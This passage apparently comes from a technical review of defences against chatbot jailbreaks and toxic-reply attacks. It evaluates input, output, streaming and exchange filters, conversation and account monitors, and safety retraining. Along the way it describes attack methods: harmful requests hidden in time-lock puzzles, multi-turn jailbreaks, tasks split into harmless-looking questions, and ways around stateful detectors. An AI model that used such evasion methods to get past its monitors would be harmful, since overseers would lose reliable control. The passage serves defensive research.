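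*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested six published defences that act on the user's side of the conversation, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights. The researchers used publicly known jailbreaks for harmful requests and did not adapt them to the defences, so the results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

Five of the defences work on single messages. Without a defence, jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average, and with the defences the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, the success rate was higher than with no defence. The largest increase was from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4. An increase that large would be unusual by chance in one comparison, but less unusual among 30.

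The choice of model mattered much more. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks without a filter, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of them.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation as it develops. After each user message, a program scores the conversation so far and converts the score into a piece of evidence:

ℓ = ln (chance of this score in an attack / chance of this score in ordinary use)

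The monitor adds up the evidence, never letting the total G fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with an alarm if Gᵢ ≥ h

If a score is twice as likely in an attack as in ordinary use, it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total. Four such scores add up to 2.8, which would not trigger an alarm if the threshold h were 3. This method, called CUSUM, detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the evidence tends to rise once an attack begins.

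In the audit, Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 attack conversations of four user messages each. A jailbreak succeeded in 2,526 of them (42.1%). The monitor raised an alarm in 829 of the 6,000 (13.8%).

| | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 306 | 523 |
| No alarm | 2,220 | 2,951 |

The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks. Attempts that triggered an alarm succeeded less often than those that did not (36.9% versus 42.9%).

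Pratap and colleagues count the 523 alarms in the right-hand column as false positives and calculate a false-positive rate of 15.1%. But all the conversations seem to have been attacks, so an alarm during a failed attack is not clearly a mistake. The rate should therefore not be read as the share of innocent conversations that the monitor would interrupt. Some of those alarms might have stopped an attack, but even if all 523 did, the monitor would have caught only 829 of 3,049 attacks, or 27%.

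The alarm rate was also a poor indicator of how often a model was jailbroken. On DeepSeek-R1, 75.7% of conversations ended in a jailbreak and 12.7% set off an alarm. On Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 21.0% and 26.8%. Across all six models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.1, although the paper describes them as anti-correlated.

These results are weaker evidence against conversation monitors in general, because a better scorer or a different rule for combining scores might have done much better. The published monitor had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark, but its description did not specify how to combine scores over a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues supplied the CUSUM rule themselves. A keyword-based scorer rated half of the conversations and a language model rated the other half, but the paper does not give separate results. Llama Guard 3 classified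 the jailbreaks as successful or not, and humans checked a subset.

One finding does not depend on the monitor. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-message attack but gave way in three-quarters of the longer conversations.

### Must a weaker filter miss something?

The failures so far might come from poor training data or badly chosen rules. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some failures would remain however well an operator designed the filter. They prove that there can be language models for which every input filter much faster than the model fails.

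The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when a number, squared t times in a row, is divided by n:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10, a solver squares 2 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, then repeats this with each result nine more times, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. They calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is so large that nobody else can find its factors. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that the solver must then do all t steps one after another, and that extra computers do not help.

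In the theorem, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking message. The model has time to recover the request and follow it, but the faster filter does not. To the filter, these messages look just like innocent ones, so

P(block | disguised message) ≈ P(block | innocent message)

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent messages would catch only about 1% of disguised attacks. To catch most of the attacks, it would have to block most innocent messages too.

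The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent messages vary enough to leave room for the hidden content. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights or internal calculations while it is in use. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by pointing out that an operator with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

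The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns a model built for the proof, which looks for hidden puzzles in its input, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which first seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it does not show that any deployed chatbot has the weakness.

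The theorem rules out a guarantee that a small, fast filter can protect every possible model. For a model without the behaviour described above, it does not estimate how many harmful messages a filter will miss. It also does not apply to filters that use the model's internal calculations or are as powerful as the model, such as the general language models that Waibl and colleagues tested, though these filters can still make mistakes.

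The practical problem with toxic speech is also much simpler than a cryptographic puzzle, because many of ToxicBuddy's queries contain nothing harmful for a filter to find. Ball and colleagues extend their argument to output filters by imagining replies whose harm no efficient program can recognise. Hateful sentences are rarely that hard to recognise, because they do harm through what readers understand them to mean.

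## Filters on the chatbot's reply

An output filter checks the chatbot's reply and determines whether the user sees it. The simplest kind checks only the reply, not the user's message, so it can flag a hateful answer to a bland question about the news as easily as a hateful answer to an insult. Output filters are therefore the obvious defence against ToxicBuddy's queries, which give an input filter little to detect.

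Such filters are older than ToxicBuddy. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran a safety classifier on both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If it flagged either, the program instead sent a fixed, noncommittal sentence or an offer to change the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, picked at random. The program kept this substitute in the conversation so the chatbot could respond naturally to the user's next message.

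An output filter can err by letting a toxic reply reach the user or by blocking a good one. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid offending anyone by evading every question, but it would be dull to talk to.

### Checking a reply before it is finished

An input filter has the whole message from the start, but an output filter has to wait for the chatbot to write. If the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and the operator checks only complete replies, the user waits ten seconds to see a 500-token reply. That delay would hardly matter for a chatbot that posts in public, as Grok does on X, but people using a chat window expect to read the reply as the chatbot writes it. If the operator shows the text immediately and checks it at the end, the user may read toxic text before the filter catches it.

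A streaming filter checks the reply in pieces while the chatbot is still writing. If sentences are 20 tokens long, an operator could hold back each one until the filter has passed it, with a delay of less than half a second. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a streaming filter that does most of its checking while the chatbot writes the next words, so it adds little delay to a harmless reply. It also stops the chatbot partway through unsafe replies, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe reply, depending on the benchmark.

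The filter must classify the reply before it is complete. A history lesson may quote a slur in one sentence and explain its origins in the next. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter that reacts to the opening may interrupt a legitimate answer, while one that waits until the evidence is clear may let the harmful part through.

Filters built for complete replies handle partial text badly. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), they must reprocess the text at every step, and they tend to stop a harmful reply late because they judge complete text better. The paper's alternative is a filter trained on 29,000 exchanges with a label for each token. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses a similar method with 584,575 English replies, in which the labels for unsafe text start where the harm begins.

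*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a filter to predict whether the rest of the reply will be harmful. The filter can act before the chatbot has written anything forbidden, and it missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable filter trained to identify where harm begins. However, it can also stop a reply that would have been harmless, and nobody can check because the chatbot never finishes the reply.

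Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2.5% of harmless 25-sentence replies.

### The safety filter against ToxicBuddy

Si and colleagues tested ToxicBuddy against a safety filter from ParlAI, the software library that supplied their BlenderBot models. The filter replaces unsafe text with a marker, and the operator decides what to show instead. The table gives the non-toxic-to-toxic rate before and after filtering, based on Perspective's toxicity scores.

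| Attack | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.27% → 0.37% | 6.67% → 0.80% | 8.27% → 2.93% |
| Best clusters | 4.03% → 0.37% | 10.57% → 1.07% | 10.43% → 2.90% |
| Three-word openings | 3.97% → 0.50% | 9.90% → 1.23% | 10.70% → 3.83% |

The filter removed about nine in ten successes on the two BlenderBots and about two in three on DialoGPT, so an attacker needs many more queries. Against BlenderBot-large, the best-clusters attack needs 21 queries for a 90% chance of a toxic reply without the filter and 215 with it. The increase is smaller against DialoGPT, where the three-word openings need 21 queries without the filter and 59 with it.

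Blocked replies can also count as flags. On BlenderBot-large, the filter removed about nine toxic replies for every one it let through. If the operator closed each account after its first blocked reply, only about 10% of accounts would get a toxic reply before being closed. On DialoGPT, about 36% would. These percentages assume that the filter blocks only toxic replies.

The paper does not state whether the filter judged the queries or the replies. On BlenderBot-medium, the filter lowered the success rates of the three attacks by 2.90, 3.66 and 3.47 percentage points. The dialogue safety classifier that Si and colleagues used as a second judge had labelled almost the same shares of the replies unsafe (2.90%, 3.67% and 3.47%). On BlenderBot-large, the two sets of figures agree to within 0.07 points. Such close agreement would be expected if the filter was the same classifier, or nearly the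 same, and judged the replies.

DialoGPT does not fit this explanation. Its success rates fell by 5.3 to 7.5 points, although the safety classifier had flagged less than 4% of its replies. A filter cannot remove more replies than it flags, so the tests on DialoGPT must have differed in some way that the paper leaves out.

Si and colleagues also claim that the filter greatly reduces the chatbot's usefulness, because users who send non-toxic messages do not get a proper reply, but they did not measure this loss. If the filter was the safety classifier applied to replies, the loss was probably small. They found that in ordinary polite conversation, that classifier flagged 0.31% of replies from BlenderBot-medium, 0.10% from BlenderBot-large and none from DialoGPT. Most of the replies it blocked during the attack were ones that Perspective also rated as toxic, so users lost little by not seeing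 them.

Xu and colleagues measured usefulness directly, by having people rate how engaging the chatbots were. They report that their new methods, which included a better-trained filter, made the chatbots safer and kept them about as engaging as the best existing ones.

### The same filter against whole conversations

Chen and colleagues tested ParlAI's filter against ToxicChat, their chatbot that provokes other chatbots over five turns. In this test, the filter clearly checked the victim's replies. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply, first averaged over four ways of arranging ToxicChat's training data, then for the version trained on comments in order of increasing toxicity.

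| Version of ToxicChat | BlenderBot-small | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four | 34.5% → 5.1% | 15.3% → 2.3% | 21.9% → 2.5% |
| Increasing toxicity | 60% → 10% | 33% → 2% | 41% → 9% |

The paper's introduction describes the remaining 5.1%, 2.3% and 2.5% as non-toxic-to-toxic rates, but its results section shows that they count toxic replies to any message. These figures are also averages that include two weak versions of the attack. An attacker would use the strongest version, which still succeeded 9% or 10% of the time on two of the three chatbots. Chen and colleagues do not report how the filter affects ToxicChat when it uses its prepared opening sentences, a setup that had reached 65% on DialoGPT-large.

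They applied the filter after the conversations ended, removing the replies it flagged. In a deployed system, the substitute reply would have entered the conversation and changed what followed. This might weaken the attack, because the victim could no longer build on its own earlier abuse. As with ToxicBuddy, the paper claims a loss of usefulness without measuring it.

### Why the filter and the judge must differ

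In both studies, one classifier filtered the replies and another judged what was left. If the same classifier did both jobs with the same threshold, the measured success rate after filtering would be zero, however bad the classifier was. The measured rate is

P(judge flags the reply and filter passes it)

and a single classifier cannot both flag and pass the same text. Perspective found 64% of the toxic sentences in the human-labelled sample. As a filter, it would let through 36 of every 100 such sentences, and as a judge it would then miss exactly those 36.

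Using a different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two classifiers might both pass prejudice expressed without slurs, for example.

A judge can also make a filter look worse than it is. If a filter removed every toxic reply but the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the measured attack success rate would be about 1%. The 1.07% remaining on BlenderBot-large is small enough to consist largely of such errors, but it could also leave out toxic replies that both the filter and the judge missed. Checking this would require people to label a sample of the replies that passed the filter.

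### Two filters on the forum posts

The forum measurement shows how an output filter would compare with the tone filter on the user's message. On BlenderBot-small, toxic replies to non-toxic messages made up 5.21% of traffic, and toxic replies of any kind 8.38%. Suppose an output filter catches 64% of these and wrongly flags 4.7% of non-toxic replies, as Perspective seems to have done in the human-labelled sample. The toxic replies that still reach users then make up

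8.38% × (1 − 0.64) = 3.0%

of traffic. If a perfect tone filter first blocks every toxic message, only the toxic replies to non-toxic messages are left for the output filter, and the remainder is

5.21% × (1 − 0.64) = 1.9%

The table adds the good replies that users would lose. All the figures are shares of total traffic.

| Filters | Toxic replies that reach users | Total blocked | Good replies lost |
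|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect tone filter on messages | 5.2% | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Output filter | 3.0% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| Both | 1.9% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

The imperfect output filter does better than the perfect tone filter on every measure. It loses less than one good reply for each toxic one it stops. Adding the tone filter as well loses about 21 more good replies for each further toxic one it prevents. An operator might still want to block abusive messages for reasons other than preventing toxic replies.

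These figures are only an illustration. The filter's error rates are based on human labels, whereas Perspective labelled the forum traffic. The calculation also assumes that the filter works equally well on replies to toxic and non-toxic messages.

### When the harm lies in the conversation

A filter that checks only the reply cannot detect when a chatbot has politely agreed with a hateful statement. Most early safety classifiers were trained on single sentences and had this weakness.

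Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a message was offensive given the messages before it. To collect training conversations, they asked crowdworkers to lure several chatbots into unsafe replies, which produced 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. Annotators marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and a third of these came from the chatbots.

For current assistants, the more serious problem is an attacker who deliberately exploits the gap between the two filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that separate input and output filters could each pass their own part of an exchange that was harmful as a whole. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. That loss matters to someone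 who needs accurate instructions, but probably matters little to someone who wants a hateful sentence.

An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the user's message, as an input filter would. As the chatbot writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens along with the message and the earlier part of the reply. A harmful reply that looks harmless by itself may be easy to recognise when read with the question.

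Access to the question also gives the classifier a shortcut. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that in most collections of test replies, nearly every harmful reply is harmful from its first token, so a guard can score well by judging only the user's message. Such a guard would miss a toxic answer to a harmless question, and it would do no better than the tone filter on the forum traffic. A guard's accuracy on replies is therefore informative only if the test includes harmless messages with harmful replies and harmful messages with harmless replies.

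### Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensive tests of reply filters come from Anthropic, which has published two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Both target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not toxic speech. A language model generates training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The company can cover a new kind of harm by changing the list and generating new examples.

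*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines an input filter with a streaming output filter. After each token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and stops the reply when the estimate passes a threshold. Because a stop cannot be undone, the researchers gradually shifted the output filter's training from the score at each token to the highest score so far.

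Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They spent more than 3,000 hours and did not find one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it impractical to deploy.

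One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged a reply. That is roughly a hundred words, which might be a minor leak from a long technical answer but is more than enough for an insult, so the same error would make a filter for toxic speech fail completely.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' messages to see what each part of the defence contributed. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the model had only its refusal training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input filter had missed. The researchers did not report a result for the output filter alone.

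A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme for the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

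### A cheap check before an expensive one

An exchange classifier needs more compute than separate filters because a larger model reads the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that their first version needed 50% more. They reduced this overhead with a cascade, in which a low-compute classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which used a quick first check to rule out most of the image.

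If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second (c₁ ≈ 0.33c₂) and passed about 10% of traffic on to it (e ≈ 0.10). On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on everything, and most of that went to the first classifier.

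The final system uses a linear probe for the first check. As a language model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. By one estimate in the paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate classifier with 4 billion. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, about one-eighth as much.

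When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's, weighting them nearly equally. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the second classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags, so the probe's threshold must be low enough to catch nearly everything harmful.

A probe that judged each token separately would raise many false alarms, so during training the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens. If positive scores mean harm, one token scoring 3 among fifteen scoring −1 gives an average of −0.75, and the filter does not react.

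They also had to deal with replies that start harmlessly and then turn harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect the harmless opening, because it belongs to a reply labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position t a weight proportional to

exp(zₜ / τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight rises with it. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can treat an innocent opening as innocent. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because in use it would cut off the rest of the reply.

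### What the testers found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, separate filters = 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
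|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The final system needs over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The cascade accounts for only part of this saving. Before the researchers added a first check, a newer version of the compute-intensive classifier and a more efficient way of running it had already cut computing by a factor of three.

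The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused. This is 87% lower than the 0.38% reported for the first generation, but in the table's fairer comparison the rate falls only from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They had earlier found four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters, in 27 hours on average.

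This is encouraging, but the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in safety. The safety ranking rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier and the separate filters were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Testers found one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, higher than the 0.019 measured for the separate filters. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

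Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Nobody in the testing programme found one for the first cascade, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The 198,000 attempts on the final system are less than a third of the 660,000 queries that UK AISI's automated search used against one company's filter.

An outsider with a few dozen queries would have almost no chance of discovering such an attack alone. If someone else found it and shared it, the outsider could use it in very few queries until the company noticed.

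It is unclear how much of this protection would carry over to toxic speech. The same design could work with a different constitution. But building a weapon takes many correct steps, so a filter that stops the answer halfway still prevents most of the harm, whereas a toxic reply can do its harm in one sentence. People also disagree more about what counts as toxic, so a filter for it would probably raise more false alarms than the one refusal in 2,000 measured here.

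### Which filter can catch which exchange

The four kinds of query-reply pair come from scoring the query and the reply separately, so a polite reply that agrees with an insult counts as non-toxic. Only an exchange classifier is designed to detect such cases. The table assumes that the input filter checks for toxic wording and the output filter checks only the reply.

| Query and reply | Input filter | Output filter | Exchange classifier |
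|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic query, toxic reply | Can block it before the chatbot answers | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Toxic query, non-toxic reply | Blocks the message, usually at the cost of a harmless reply | Passes it, even if the reply agrees with the abuse | Can catch a reply that agrees with the abuse and pass the rest |
| Non-toxic query, toxic reply | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it if it really reads the reply |
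| Non-toxic query, non-toxic reply | Any flag is a false alarm | Any flag is a false alarm | Can catch the rare exchange that is harmful only as a whole |

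## Retraining the model and monitoring accounts

A filter checks one exchange at a time and does not change the chatbot. An operator can also retrain the model to give fewer toxic replies, or examine many queries together for signs of an attack. Neither defence depends on recognising any single message as harmful, which helps against queries as bland as ToxicBuddy's.

### Two retrained chatbots from 2022

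Besides the safety filter, Si and colleagues tested two versions of BlenderBot that had gone through extra training. One was the product of knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). The same word describes a rival copying a model without permission, but here the operator shrinks its own. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token w, by minimising

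−Σ p_teacher(w) × ln p_student(w)

If the teacher gives "sad" a probability of 60% and "angry" 30%, the student learns that both are reasonable choices. The distilled chatbot was BlenderBot-medium, which was also one of the three victims in the open-world tests.

The other was BlenderBot-large after fine-tuning on SaFeRDialogues, a set of 10,000 conversations that go wrong, for instance because of a rude reply. Crowdworkers gave feedback on each failure and steered each conversation back to something pleasant. The table lists the non-toxic-to-toxic rates.

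| Attack | BlenderBot-large | Distilled chatbot | Recovery fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.67% | 3.27% | 2.77% |
| Best clusters | 10.57% | 4.03% | 3.97% |
| Three-word openings | 9.90% | 3.97% | 5.73% |

Each change removed between 42% and 62% of the successes. An attacker using the best clusters would need 56 or 57 queries, instead of 21, for a 90% chance of a toxic reply. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the safety filter's, which raised the number to 215.

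The distillation result does not show that distillation makes a chatbot safer. BlenderBot-large has 2.7 billion weights and BlenderBot-medium has 360 million, so the difference in size, rather than training, could explain the drop. A fair test would compare two chatbots of 360 million weights, one distilled and one trained in the ordinary way. There is also no obvious reason why a student model would become polite by imitating a teacher model that is sometimes toxic.

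An operator willing to run the smaller chatbot hardly needs to know the cause. With the safety filter added, an attacker using the best clusters would need more than 600 queries for a 90% chance of success. But an operator who wants to keep the larger model can't learn from this comparison how to make it safer.

Recovery fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same size, but its effect may be partly accidental. The training conversations teach a chatbot to respond well after someone objects to a rude remark, whereas ToxicBuddy sends a single message, so nobody has objected yet. Training on civil replies probably made the chatbot more civil in general.

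Before the fine-tuning, the three-word openings were slightly less effective than the best clusters, but afterwards they were clearly more effective. An operator who tested only the best clusters would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk. All these queries came from TwitterBot, but an attacker could prepare new ones on the fine-tuned chatbot itself, since its developers released it.

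### How current assistants learn what not to say

The chatbots of 2022 learned mainly by imitating conversations. Current assistants go through two further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety training long focused on the user's request, rewarding the model for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the weakness of this approach. The company's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a more malicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

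For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training, which judges the answer. In the first stage, the model reads the written policy for the relevant kind of harm and chooses between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then trains on the resulting answers, after another model has removed the unsafe ones. In the second stage, each answer earns a reward of

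r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1. A general explanation with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, so training favours it over both.

Training with a reward that depends on the model's answer also suits toxic speech, because it can penalise a hateful reply whatever the question was. A pointed question about politics contains nothing to refuse, so a model that has only learned when to refuse may have learned nothing about how to answer it. Such questions must come up in training for the reward to help.

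Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in two otherwise matched experimental models, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Reviewers from outside OpenAI rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the company's policy.

| | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
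| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

A language model also graded answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

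The matched pair is better evidence about the training method than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which also differ in design, data and general ability. In the matched pair, the gain in helpfulness is large, but the reviewers' safety ratings are so close that Yuan and colleagues describe them as equal. Automated grading showed a clear safety gain on requests with unclear intent and on malicious requests for hateful content, but a small loss on malicious requests for illicit help.

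None of this measures how well the model resists an attacker who prepares for it, and jailbreaks prepared on an open model have worked on GPT-5. Making failures milder also helps less with toxic speech, where a single sentence can do the harm.

Other researchers are taking a similar approach to OpenAI's. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

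### What a provider can do with a history

Retraining lowers the success rate of each query, but an attacker can respond by sending more. Account-level monitoring makes that harder by examining many queries from one account, or from a group of accounts, together. A provider might proceed as follows:

1. It links each query to a user, normally through the account. Libon and colleagues list behavioural fingerprinting and the monitoring of coordinated activity among the methods that can connect several accounts.
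2. It keeps a history of each user's queries and replies for a limited time.
3. It looks for patterns in that history, such as a growing number of flags or a series of nearly identical messages.
4. If the evidence passes a threshold, it slows the account down, asks a person to review it, or closes it.

Counting flags is the simplest of these checks, but it works only if the filters flag something. Comparing requests for similarity can reveal an attack even when the filters miss every message. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests that the chatbot has already refused, as a strong sign that someone is working on a jailbreak. Honest users also reword refused requests, especially when the refusal was a mistake, so near-copies are weak evidence unless they are numerous or persistent. The paper also recommends tracking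 sudden changes in what a user seems to want.

### Stateful detection

Security researchers call a defence stateful if it remembers earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced the idea of catching attacks on classifiers this way in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), working with image classifiers. They observed that an attacker searching for a misleading picture sends long runs of almost identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom do.

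Their detector converts each picture x into a list of 256 numbers, E(x), so that pictures that look alike get similar lists. It then finds the k earlier pictures from the same account that are closest to the new one and averages the distances:

d(x) = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(xₖ)‖) / k

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the provider treats the account as an attacker's. The researchers used k = 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

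The researchers ran two standard attacks and cleared the detector's history after each detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account. One attack needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as soon as the detector can react because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison.

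An attacker who sends no more than 50 queries would therefore never trigger this detector. Fifty of ToxicBuddy's basic queries have about an 81% chance of getting at least one toxic reply from BlenderBot-medium, the most resistant of the three open-world victim models. The operator could compare each message with fewer earlier ones, but innocent users often send two or three similar messages in a row. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the operator would then have to set a stricter standard for similarity, which would make the detector easier to avoid.

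Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who disguised their queries, and the most successful still triggered 97 detections on average. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that four such detectors, including the original, were highly vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a newer detector and reports that one of these adaptive attacks could beat it only by distorting the image so much that the attack no longer served its purpose.

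Some of the difficulty is inherent. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks a detector of this kind can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

Detecting similar queries also fails when the attacker will accept any error. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that their classifier misread about 8% of ordinary pictures, so someone who wanted any misread picture could try unrelated ones and expect to succeed after about 13. An attacker who will accept any toxic reply can likewise change the subject with every message.

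### Evidence from chatbots

Most research on users' chatbot histories concerns other harms. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study people who split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. They wrote 4,800 candidate questions about biological and computer security and kept only those that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and capable models without safety training could answer. Fifty biology questions remained.

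GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of these questions when asked directly, at most 18.7% under the jailbreaks tested, and as many as 50.6% when the attacker split up the task. Each attempt used no more than twelve calls to GPT-5, so a monitor would have very little history to examine. The split-up questions were also much harder to tell from innocent ones than the jailbreaks were.

In their proposed defence, the provider records each user's queries and replies and blocks the user once the combined evidence suggests misuse. They call this promising but conclude that attackers still have a considerable advantage. The defence relies on separate questions adding up to a recognisable goal, whereas ToxicBuddy's queries are independent attempts, each of which either draws a toxic reply or fails.

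*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for people who query a model in order to copy it. It compares a window of recent queries with queries that the provider trusts, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, the calculation is

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within trusted queries − 2 × average similarity between the two

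Suppose that trusted queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. If recent queries are of the same kind, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the recent queries instead average 0.6 with one another but still 0.3 with the trusted ones, the result rises to 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3, even if no single query looks unusual.

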